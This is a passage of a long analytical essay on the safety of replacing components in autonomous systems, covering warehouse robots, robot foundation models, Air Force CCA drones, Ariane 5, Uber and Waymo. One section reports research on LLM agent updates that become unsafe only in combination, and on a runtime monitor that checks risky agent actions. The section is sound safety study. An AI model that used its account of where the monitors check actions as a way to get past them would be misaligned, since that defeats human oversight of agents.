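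The designer was a language model with 27 billion parameters. It first tried to write a complete controller, and then a smaller program that adjusts the commands of an existing one. It had six rounds of attempts at each, but none of its programs passed the tests under any of the three specifications. It then chose from 384 ready-made designs, so the main results are about selecting a component rather than writing one.

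Of the 384 designs, 12 met the derived requirement in a set of 482 test scenarios, and all 12 kept the robot safe when neighboring components were at the limits of their contracts. The mission-only tests passed 112 designs, of which 88 were unsafe at those limits and 24 were safe. Since only 12 designs met the derived requirement, it rejected at least 12 safe ones and was therefore stricter than necessary.

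The language model's first choice under the mission-only requirement was safe, as were its choices under the other two specifications. Only 3 of its 20 further mission-only choices were unsafe, although 79 percent of the designs that passed that requirement were unsafe. The safe choice under the natural-language task is a single result, but it suggests that telling a designer about the neighbors' limits may provide much of the benefit. The quotient's advantage is that software can produce the list and update it when a neighbor's contract changes.

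### What 30 clean episodes prove

Damera and colleagues then ran the chosen designs in a full simulation with the robot's actual perception, localization and drive software. They included one of the unsafe designs, and every design passed all 30 ordinary episodes.

If a design fails with probability p, it passes N independent episodes in a row with probability (1 − p) to the power N. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is therefore:

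1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After 30 episodes without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5 percent. A design that fails in one of every 30 episodes on average would pass such a test about 36 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. The limit is the same for the safe and unsafe designs because both had the same record.

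To expose the unsafe design, Damera and colleagues searched for a difficult setting that the neighboring components' contracts allowed. The position estimate had the largest error its contract allowed while the robot was moving, the worker's reported position was shifted toward its error limit, and the worker walked at 0.6 meters per second. The robot came closer to the worker than the required clearance in 6 of 22 episodes, once within 0.14 meters. It still reached the dock in every episode, and every fixed component met its guarantee.

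The rate of 6 failures in 22 comes from a setting chosen to cause failures, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. If 1 trip in 100 resembled that setting, the design would fail about once in 370 trips, and 30 test episodes would have a 92 percent chance of showing no failures.

The design chosen under the derived requirement passed all four of its episodes in the difficult setting. Four passes are weak evidence, since the unsafe design would pass four in a row about 28 percent of the time. The distances are more convincing because the safe design never came closer than 1.42 meters.

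### Why tests with ideal neighbors miss the problem

Developers often test a component by replacing its neighbors with simple stand-ins that always work perfectly. Suppose two controllers are identical except that one adds a margin for the age of each report and the other ignores it. With perfect stand-ins, every report has an age of zero, so both controllers give the same commands, and no number of test scenarios can distinguish them. On the robot, where reports can be 0.40 seconds old, the controller with the margin stops in time, but the one without it may not.

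Damera and colleagues prove this for any two components that behave identically when their neighbors are ideal. The remedy, which they used to test the derived requirement, is to replace the neighbors with stand-ins that perform as badly as their contracts allow. A test engineer can build those stand-ins only if someone has written down the tolerances.

A broken assumption is easier to test for once someone knows about it. A perfect stand-in for localization works at any turning rate, so it hides the harm done by a controller that turns too fast, but a test can check the turning rate directly. Damera and colleagues demonstrated this with a controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second and then stops before docking. It passed every scenario in the mission-only tests but failed every scenario in the tests for the derived requirement. In all nine full-simulation episodes, the robot stopped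 26 centimeters from the dock and reported success. The first version of the researchers' own reference controller also turned too fast, at 1.9 radians per second.

### Changing a neighbor's contract

Replacing a neighboring component can make an unchanged controller unsafe. Damera and colleagues examined this by changing one limit at a time, using 288 of the designs and an earlier set of 98 scenarios.

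| Contracts of the fixed components | Safe designs | Meet the derived requirement | Meet the mission-only requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Perception reports up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Perception reports up to 0.20 s old | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position at rest up to 0.20 m off, instead of 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Slower perception makes half of the safe controllers unsafe, even though their software hasn't changed. The mission-only tests can't detect this because they use perfect stand-ins whichever product is installed. No design is safe with the less accurate localization, because a robot whose position estimate can be off by 20 centimeters can't reliably stop within 10 centimeters of a dock.

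The quotient matched the set of safe designs exactly in all four cases, but it refers to facts the controller can't observe, such as the worker's true distance. The derived requirement tightens the quotient to refer only to observable signals, which makes it usable but excludes some safe designs. With the slower perception, it rejects all 12 designs that are still safe.

These experiments depend on correct contracts for the fixed components. Before judging any controller, Damera and colleagues tested those components and had to change four limits and repair the camera projection. For instance, the heading estimate was accurate only at rest and lagged by up to 13 degrees when the robot turned on the spot. In another test, the language model wrote part of the perception system against a quotient. Its code passed all 30 full-simulation episodes, but only after an earlier run had exposed a lost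 laser scan that the test scenarios did not include.

### Updates that are safe separately and unsafe together

The warehouse experiment varied one component at a time. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed two or three parts to test whether updates that pass separately are still safe together. They studied software agents in which a language model works with a stored memory, written instructions, reusable skills and tools. These parts aren't levels of a hierarchy, since none of them sends commands to another and all of them influence the same model.

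In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has a rule that lets members of an authorized group use stored bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores an account in memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to an account, but together they do.

For each pair of updates, researchers ran the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. A pair was eligible only if the original agent and both single-update versions were safe and still did the task. The researchers then looked for violations that appeared only with both updates, and inspected the agent's actions to confirm that the combination was responsible. None of the updates was designed to cause harm.

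| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Unsafe with the new monitor | Unsafe when every action is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 | 0 |

The percentages are weak evidence of how often such failures would occur in use. All the AgentDojo cases were variants of one request, to calculate a refund, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures may come from only a few underlying problems. The Agent Security Bench tasks were much more varied, but each agent gained one tool with potentially serious consequences, such as a system shutdown control, and the researchers removed tasks that might have authorized its use.

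Testing every pair wouldn't be enough either. In 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the agent became unsafe only when all three updates were present. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 10 stored versions of each of three parts, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three parts, and one more version of any part adds 120.

To avoid checking every action, Zhang and colleagues' monitor uses a record of groups of updates that might interact, which a smaller language model helps to compile. When a decision involves every update in a group, the monitor checks the resulting action before it takes effect. It checked 20 to 34 percent of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. On AgentDojo, the monitor left 2 failures, while two existing methods that examine updates before installation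 left 6 and 8.

These results are probably optimistic, because the monitor judged actions by the same criteria the benchmarks used for scoring. They show that the monitor usually checks actions at the right moments, but not that it would detect harm in a setting where nobody had defined it in advance. Unlike a Simplex monitor, this one also has no proof that its list of groups is complete.

### Networks that are better on average

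A retrained network can introduce new errors even when it is the only component that changes. Developers usually justify such an update with a higher average score, which doesn't show whether the new network handles everything the old one did. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that are negative flips, and:

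change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose an old pedestrian detector is right on 900 of 1,000 test images and its replacement is right on 930. These scores are consistent with no negative flips and 30 positive ones. They are also consistent with 70 negative flips and 100 positive ones, in which case all 70 of the replacement's errors are on images the old detector got right.

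A change in which errors a component makes matters when people have adapted the rest of the system to the old errors. For example, a delivery company might keep its robots away from glass bus shelters because the old detector missed people there. If the new detector finds people at bus shelters but misses them beside hedges, its errors could all occur on the approved routes.

The problem persists in newer models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates of more than 60 percent for some language model updates and tasks. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Rates are high for some tasks, such as summarization, partly because even a small drop in score counts as a flip. Retraining an add-on to the new model for compatibility with the old one reduced the flips and kept most of the improvement.

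An update can also lose robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs on which the old network withstands small malicious changes but the new one doesn't. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that negative flips can affect even inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. A monitor that intervenes only when confidence is low would miss these errors.

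This research concerns image classifiers and language models, not complete robots, but it suggests a simple precaution. A company that keeps its test images can run both networks on them, list the negative flips and check whether they cluster in conditions that the safety case relies on.

### Exchanging the model that gives a robot its instructions

Many recent robots have two large learned components. A reasoning model breaks a task into short instructions, such as "put the red cup on the plate". An action model takes each instruction along with the camera images and produces the movements. The interface is ordinary language, so almost any reasoning model can be connected to almost any action model.

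*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one action model under two of Google's reasoning models. The robots' progress score on complex tasks was nearly twice as high with the specialized robotics model, GR-ER 1.5, as with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was unreliable in that role. Google has since released a new reasoning model, announced in July 2026 (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*), and a new action model, announced in November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The earlier result doesn't show how well any new pairing works.

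In a more systematic study from Google DeepMind, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) changed one component of a simulated two-armed robot at a time, with 1,000 trials for each type of task. The table shows some of the replacements on long tasks, which require several actions in sequence. "Thinking" means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

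| Old component | New component | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model | Same model with thinking | 48.7% | 58.2% |
| Small reasoning model with thinking | Largest model with thinking | 58.2% | 53.1% |
| Small action model | Larger action model | 41.3% | 52.4% |
| Small action model | Same model, trained further in the test simulator | 41.3% | 7.5% |

The last result is the most useful warning for anyone replacing a component, because the extra training lowered success even though its demonstrations came from the same simulated environment as the tests. Hu and colleagues think the training made the action model worse at following slightly reworded instructions. On short tasks, success fell only from 63.4 to 54.6 percent, so testing short tasks alone would have made the problem look much smaller. In contract terms, the retrained model could handle fewer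 instructions than before, although both versions took any English sentence as input.

Another company's action model showed the same pattern. Training it further on a single instruction reduced its success rate from 73.3 to 32.0 percent. The small differences between reasoning models are harder to interpret, partly because the paper reports two different success rates for its standard arrangement on long tasks, 52.4 and 58.2 percent.

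*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) tested seven reasoning models above an unchanged action model, one of them at three levels of effort. Average success in simulation ranged from 44.3 to 53.3 percent, compared with 12.8 percent when the action model received the full task directly. That gain isn't due to reasoning alone, because the system also included conventional programs for grasping and placing objects. The comparison among the nine versions is fairer because they all had the same tools.

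In this study, the specialized robotics model had no clear advantage. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 averaged 48.0 percent success, the same as the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 53.3 percent. But replacing Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with Claude Opus 4.7 would have reduced success on some tasks, for example from 34 to 22 percent on one group with altered goals. With only 10 trials per task, some of that difference may be due to chance.

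The new top level also brought a new kind of failure. On a real robot arm, the system failed in 4 of 150 trials, and in two of these the reasoning model wrongly concluded that the robot had succeeded. Neither of the simpler systems in the comparison could fail this way, because neither checked whether the robot had succeeded.

*SWAP* (Das, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) switches between action models in the middle of a task. A learned rule selects one of several models at each decision step, which raised the success rate on real tasks by up to 33 percentage points. The success rate does not measure whether the robot moves safely at the moment of a switch.

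### What the designs can detect

Most of the robot-model experiments measure task success, which is a poor substitute for safety because a robot might finish more tasks and also knock more things over. Galanti and colleagues partly addressed this by usually counting a real-robot trial as a failure if the robot displaced other objects. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested safety more directly, with questions such as which objects a robot may lift if each arm can carry 10 kilograms. Developers can easily repeat these tests on a new reasoning model, but the tests cover only the model's answers, not what an action model would do with them.

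Replacing one component while keeping the others fixed shows the effect of that change only in the system tested. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, for example, a better lower level made the choice of upper level more important. With a learned action model as the lower level, a simple upper level succeeded on 40.6 percent of long tasks and the best one on 67.1 percent. They then replaced the learned model with a scripted controller that performed short tasks almost perfectly but did nothing when it couldn't parse an instruction. With this controller, the full upper level succeeded on about 95 percent of a set of difficult long tasks, while weaker versions succeeded on almost none.

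The four-version design of Zhang and colleagues can detect such interactions, but the work doubles with every additional component. Five components with one new version each can form 32 systems. Testing a component with its neighbors at their contractual limits, as Damera and colleagues did, scales better and gives some reason to expect the result to hold for untested neighbors. But it requires complete contracts, and none exists for an action model that accepts any English sentence. In that study, "safe" means safe in 482 scenarios, which does not prove safety in all scenarios.

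Damera and colleagues' warehouse simulation limits the evidence in two ways. If the computer was too busy and the robot braked for missed deadlines more than 200 times in an episode, they reran the episode on a less busy computer. That is reasonable for testing the controller's logic, but it removes the kind of timing failure that crashed Desai and colleagues' simulated drone. The simulated warehouse worker also follows a scripted path and doesn't react to the robot.

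Hu and colleagues' best system in simulation used exact information about which objects were touching, which a real robot wouldn't have. They also assumed that objects stay still while the models compute and that delays don't matter. However, a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds made a collision-free path unsafe for Peng and colleagues' sidewalk robot. Hu and colleagues tested a version without the exact contact information on a real robot, where it placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly, compared with 9 for the simple arrangement and 3 for the action model alone. That test compared complete designs, so it doesn't show what effect replacing a single component would have.

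## Deployed systems: what happened when components were replaced

Hu and colleagues tried changing the software at the top of an autonomous system in simulation while keeping the level below. The US Air Force is trying the same with real aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters and take orders from the fighters' pilots. The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force separately buys the software that carries out the pilots' orders, and wants to be able to run any supplier's program on either aircraft.

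### How the Air Force divides the software

A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, splits the software into two levels. Flight autonomy comes with the aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, says it covers the basic functions that keep the aircraft flying and safe, and that these depend heavily on the airframe. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out an order. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is developing tactics for the drones, calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat". When a human orders a takeoff, the mission autonomy sends the command to the flight autonomy. The standard fixes the interface between the two, so suppliers don't have to customize each mission program for each aircraft.

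The safety reasoning resembles runtime assurance. The flight software keeps the aircraft airworthy whatever commands the mission software sends, and it stays the same when the mission software changes. Suppliers can therefore update their mission programs often without making the aircraft unairworthy. This works only if the flight software limits dangerous commands. The YFQ-42A's flight controls have layers of protection that cap commands so that a sharp turn doesn't overstress the aircraft.

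The reasoning covers little beyond airworthiness. Mission software can still fly an airworthy aircraft into another aircraft or out of its assigned airspace. Jensen compares the new programs to student pilots and lists the first things to check: "Can you stay in your space? Can you fly? Can you avoid other aircraft?" At least two of these are safety requirements on the mission software, so an update to it needs its own safety evidence even if the flight software is flawless.

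### Two mission programs in one flight

On February 24, 2026, a YFQ-44A switched mission programs in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, took over and completed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the aircraft landed.

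This is good evidence that the interface works, because the same aircraft ran programs written by two companies. It's weaker evidence about safety, because there was only one flight and the engineers chose when to switch, so Lattice probably started from a calm and well-understood state. Gat's sequencer had to change behaviors whenever the situation required it, and an aircraft whose mission software fails during a hard turn would have to do the same. Anduril made both Lattice and the aircraft, so the test didn't pair the software with an unfamiliar aircraft.

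Moving a program to a different aircraft takes longer. Ben Bradley of Shield AI says the work takes weeks and gets faster each time. Shield AI must be able to fly both CCA models in simulation, but the Air Force paired it with Anduril for flight tests because there wasn't time to fly every combination.

The Air Force has also claimed a much larger time saving. Colonel John Dayton said that swapping a human-machine interface, the component through which people see what the software is doing and give it orders, once took four months and now takes less than five hours (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). He added that the standard was proving itself "in the lab", so the figure measures how long it takes to connect one kind of component in a laboratory. It does not include the flight tests and approval needed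 to replace an aircraft's mission software and show that the result is safe.

### The level that was supposed to be stable

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company corrected the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force, and resumed flying on May 21.

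The autopilot belongs to the flight level, and the YFQ-42A's was nearly new. About a week before the crash, the Air & Space Forces Magazine article had explained that suppliers could update mission software without worrying about the aircraft's safety because its flight software was "already settled". *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) quotes the company's president, David Alexander, on how this autopilot differed from the company's standard one. The standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, on long-endurance aircraft that don't maneuver hard. The CCA needed a fighter's autopilot, which must handle tight turns without overstressing the airframe, and that one had made about 43 flights.

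Those 9.3 million hours are excellent evidence about the standard autopilot but weak evidence about the new one, even though the same company made both and they occupy the same position in the aircraft. Even if none of the 43 flights had failed, a failure rate of up to 6.7 percent, or about 1 flight in 15, would still have been plausible by the formula that Damera and colleagues applied to 30 clean episodes.

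The new design probably also relies more heavily on the numbers that were wrong. Trimble describes it as a nonlinear inversion autopilot. Autopilots of this type contain a model of the aircraft and run it backward, starting from the motion they want and calculating the forces that would produce it. For a simple change of speed:

force commanded = assumed mass × desired acceleration

actual acceleration = desired acceleration × (assumed mass / true mass)

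If the assumed mass is 10 percent too high, the aircraft accelerates 10 percent more than it should. An error in the center of gravity makes the aircraft pitch up or down, because the lift then acts at a different distance from the balance point than the autopilot thinks. With 40,000 newtons of lift, an error of 10 centimeters leaves an unplanned turning moment of 4,000 newton-meters. Feedback from the sensors normally corrects small errors, but an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to do it. (These numbers are only illustrations. General Atomics hasn't said how large the miscalculation was.)

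A contract for the autopilot would have to include the assumption that its weight and balance figures match the real aircraft. With that written down, the engineers would have known what to check before each flight. Whether this would have prevented the crash depends on where the mistake was. If somebody entered a wrong figure, a check on the ground could have found it. If the autopilot received correct figures and then miscalculated, as the company's wording suggests, the engineers would have needed to test it against its contract over the whole range of loads.

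Neither General Atomics nor Alexander blamed the mission software, and nothing they said suggests that a swap was involved, so this isn't evidence against the division into two levels. But the division makes most of the safety argument depend on the flight level. One mission program can replace another because they all rely on the same autopilot, and if that autopilot is wrong, they are all unsafe. The repair also replaced flight software, so someone had to decide which results still applied from any mission programs tested on the YFQ-42A before April. As with the tracking error bound, changing the lower level requires re-examining more of the safety argument than changing the upper one.

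The two levels can also affect each other through the aircraft's weight. A mission program decides when to fire a missile, and a medium-range air-to-air missile weighs about 150 kilograms. Firing one changes the aircraft's weight and balance, and the autopilot needs the new figures immediately. Two mission programs can use the same message format but release weapons in a different order or during different maneuvers. Rushby warned about this kind of interaction through the physical machine, and a sensible contract would limit when the mission software may release a weapon.

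### Where the program stands

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, four months ahead of schedule despite the crash. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* also names six approved suppliers of mission software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month rounds of competition and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licenses from any of the six for six years, and it pays the full fee only if users are satisfied with the software. In February it wasn't considering Anduril's Lattice for these aircraft, so the open standard seems to have let in a late competitor.

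Stassis reported in November that Hivemind had flown several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics (*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). The YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July, and the YFQ-42A did so from an internal bay in November. Both will take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, about which the Air Force promises only limited details (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). Up to six second-generation designs could move forward, and the concept phase could end in May 2027 (Novelly, *Up to six designs could move ahead*, 2026).

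Six suppliers and two aircraft make 12 combinations, not counting versions. The Air Force is relying on the standard so that it doesn't have to test each combination from scratch. So far it has published evidence that the programs connect and fly, but very little about how it decides that a test on one combination counts for another.

### Ariane 5: old software on a faster rocket

Reusing a component is the reverse of replacing one, since the component stays the same and the machine around it changes. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on June 4, 1996, used software from Ariane 4 in its two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's position and motion. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began.

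The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) traced the loss of the rocket to a single conversion between number formats. The software converted a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value no longer fit. The unit running the software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down. Its backup had done the same a fraction of a second earlier, because it was running identical software on identical data. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply, and the rocket broke up.

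The calculation had no use in flight. It belonged to a function that aligns the unit before liftoff. On Ariane 4, leaving this function running for a while was convenient in case the countdown stopped at the last moment and had to restart. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need this, but the function still ran for about 40 seconds of flight.

The assumption that failed was that horizontal bias would stay small. The engineers had examined seven conversions that might overflow and protected four. They deliberately left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to save processing time. They believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin, which was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4.

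A written contract would probably have exposed the problem, but only if a description of Ariane 5's planned trajectory had also been available for comparison. The contract would have specified the allowed range for the unit's horizontal bias. But the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the range would have stayed in a document with nothing to check it against, just as the original reasoning had stayed in a document.

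The one contract clause that did exist made things worse, because it required the unit to stop its processor whenever it detected an error of this kind. That is reasonable for random hardware faults, since the backup can take over, but two copies of the same program fail together when the fault is in the software. In Rushby's terms, the guarantee for abnormal conditions was wrong. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

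Testing might have found the problem without a contract. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) notes that the simulations ignored the alignment function and that the tests weren't representative enough. The closed-loop tests used simulated outputs instead of the real units, and a simulated unit can't overflow. The perfect stand-ins in Damera and colleagues' warehouse had the same weakness. The Board recommended complete tests with as much real equipment as possible and realistic input data.

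### Tempe: a safety function that nobody took over

Uber's engineers, unlike Ariane's, knew that two parts of their system were incompatible. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car came from the factory with its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving.

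According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 2019 report on the crash, Uber had two technical reasons for disabling the factory system. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent a braking command.

Both are real conflicts between one component's assumptions and another's behavior, and a contract check should reveal such conflicts. Uber resolved them by removing one of the components, but it didn't reassign all of that component's job. Uber's own system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where Herzberg was going. It recognized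 an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, its designers had made it wait for one second at that point. They had also programmed it to brake hard after the wait only if that would prevent the collision altogether. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.

That left emergency braking to the human operator, who had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with the factory braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other 3. Volvo had an interest in that result, and simulations can overstate performance, but the margin is large.

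The failed assumption was that an operator would always be watching and would brake in time. A contract between Uber's software and Volvo's brakes wouldn't have exposed it, since that would only have repeated the conflicts Uber already knew about. The quotient would have done better, because it gives what the operator must guarantee for the car not to hit people when the factory braking is removed and the driving system delays and then does not brake hard. The operator would have to notice, without help, every person the car might hit and act within a second or two, for hours on a drive where almost nothing happens, a requirement few safety engineers would sign if they saw it in writing.

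After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. This ordinary change resolved the conflict while keeping both components.

### A Waymo update that changed the meaning of a stopped bus

The robotaxi company Waymo provides a clearer example of a replacement gone wrong, because it owns every car, knows which software each one was running, and has to report defects. Its account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

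Waymo's cars have long had a feature that moves them out of the way when the software detects that they are blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children may be crossing.

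The feature for making way hadn't changed, and it hadn't caused this problem before. It evidently depended on a property of the old predictions that nobody had listed as a requirement, something like "a school bus that is loading children is never waiting for us to move". The new predictor may well have been more accurate overall, but installing it exposed a bad rule in the feature for making way.

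A contract could have exposed this only if somebody had written that property down, which seems unlikely because people rarely list what a component has never done. It would have been easier to think of a requirement on the whole car, that once stopped for a school bus it must stay stopped until the lights go off. Engineers could rerun a test of this requirement after every release, whichever component had changed. Waymo's repair also addressed the whole car's behavior. It changed the priorities so that making way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus, and did not restore the old predictions.

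The first known incident was on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 an internal committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 cars had it by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the behavior and no collisions.

Companies often release software to a few cars first to catch problems like this, but doing so would probably have caught very little here. The fleet of roughly 3,000 cars received twelve citations in about 50 days, or one per 12,800 car-days. At that rate, a first stage of 100 cars would have taken about four months, on average, to receive one citation. Waymo's own monitoring detected more than the police did (the first incident produced no citation), so the real wait would have been shorter, but a trial of a week or two could easily miss a hazard this rare.

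### When the repair doesn't remove the hazard

Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the correction. An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, shows one way this could happen. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a human remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

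In that case the corrected software had stopped and stayed stopped, and the wrong information came from a human component that the update hadn't changed. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and other incidents may have other causes. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the correction was in place. This shows that the hazard remained, but not that the correction had no effect. The period before the correction lasted about two months and the period after it had lasted a year, so even a much lower rate could produce more violations in total.

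Freeway construction zones have been even harder for Waymo. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later press reports describe several remedies Waymo tried over the following months.

| Remedy | When | Next reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Operational measures to make the cars more aware of closures | After the April incidents | Seven cars enter closed lanes near San Francisco, May 18 |
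| Software that recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows down in them | June 16 to 29 | Eight incidents, October 1 to November 6 |
| Software to reduce exposure to closed lanes | November 6 | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones, November 9 |
| No freeway driving | Mid-November | None possible |

The last three entries came only a few days after the November 6 update, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates them to November 9. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. According to Rivers, the new recall covers 4,488 cars with two generations of the driving system, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November. The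 company says the incidents behind this recall caused no collisions or injuries.

According to the notice Waymo filed with NHTSA in July, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, didn't recognize the construction zone, or both. The first defect, where a car sees the cones but drives between them to get away from something else, requires a better ranking of hazards, while the second requires a better detector. Waymo changed both the ranking and the detector in June, and an outsider can't tell which change fell short. Part of the problem may be that each update addressed incidents already on record, while construction crews can close a lane in many other ways.

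Only the final remedy, taking the cars off the freeway, has a simple argument behind it. Waymo narrowed the assumptions of the safety case until the existing software could meet them, just as a company with a new pedestrian detector might stop making deliveries at dusk.

### How a release gets approved

Waymo decides for itself whether a new version is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company sets performance criteria before it launches a new software version or expands the conditions in which the cars may drive. If the analysis reveals critical problems, Waymo delays the launch until it has resolved them. It approves the change once it judges that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

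One test uses a large set of simulated conflicts, such as another car pulling out in front. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run each candidate release through the scenarios, record collisions and serious injuries, and compare the combined results with the acceptance criteria. After approval, the release goes out to the fleet in stages. Two internal groups, the Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board, handle problems in the field. In the school bus case, the committee ordered the correction, and the board decided on the recall about a month later, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses.

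Both papers are several years old, and Waymo has probably added to the process since. Still, a combined score for collisions and injuries has two weaknesses as a test of a replacement. A release could pass even if its cars illegally drive past school buses, as long as they don't hit anyone. The score can also improve while particular scenarios get worse, which is the negative flip problem. Waymo uses other tests too, so neither weakness explains by itself how the August release passed testing.

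### What can be learned from a record made mostly of failures

Accident reports and recall notices can't show how dangerous replacement is in general, or whether it's becoming safer, because nobody files a notice when a replacement causes no problems. If one company made 50 replacements and another made 5,000, and each had five recalls, their notices would look much the same, even though the first company's replacements were a hundred times as likely to cause a recall.

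Reports of success are also selective. The accounts of the midair switch and the five-hour swap came from the system's buyers and sellers, who would have had no reason to publicize an attempt that took three weeks and failed.

Fleet-wide statistics avoid some of this selection but don't isolate the effect of a single release. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that pools many software versions over a long period. The August 2025 release caused no known collisions with school buses, so it wouldn't have changed that figure.

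Even when failures are reported selectively, a single one can disprove a general rule. Ariane 5 is a counterexample to the rule that software with a good record is safe to reuse. The school bus recall refutes the idea that engineers need to retest only the component they changed. The YFQ-42A shows that the level designed as the fixed foundation of an architecture can be the least tested part of the aircraft.

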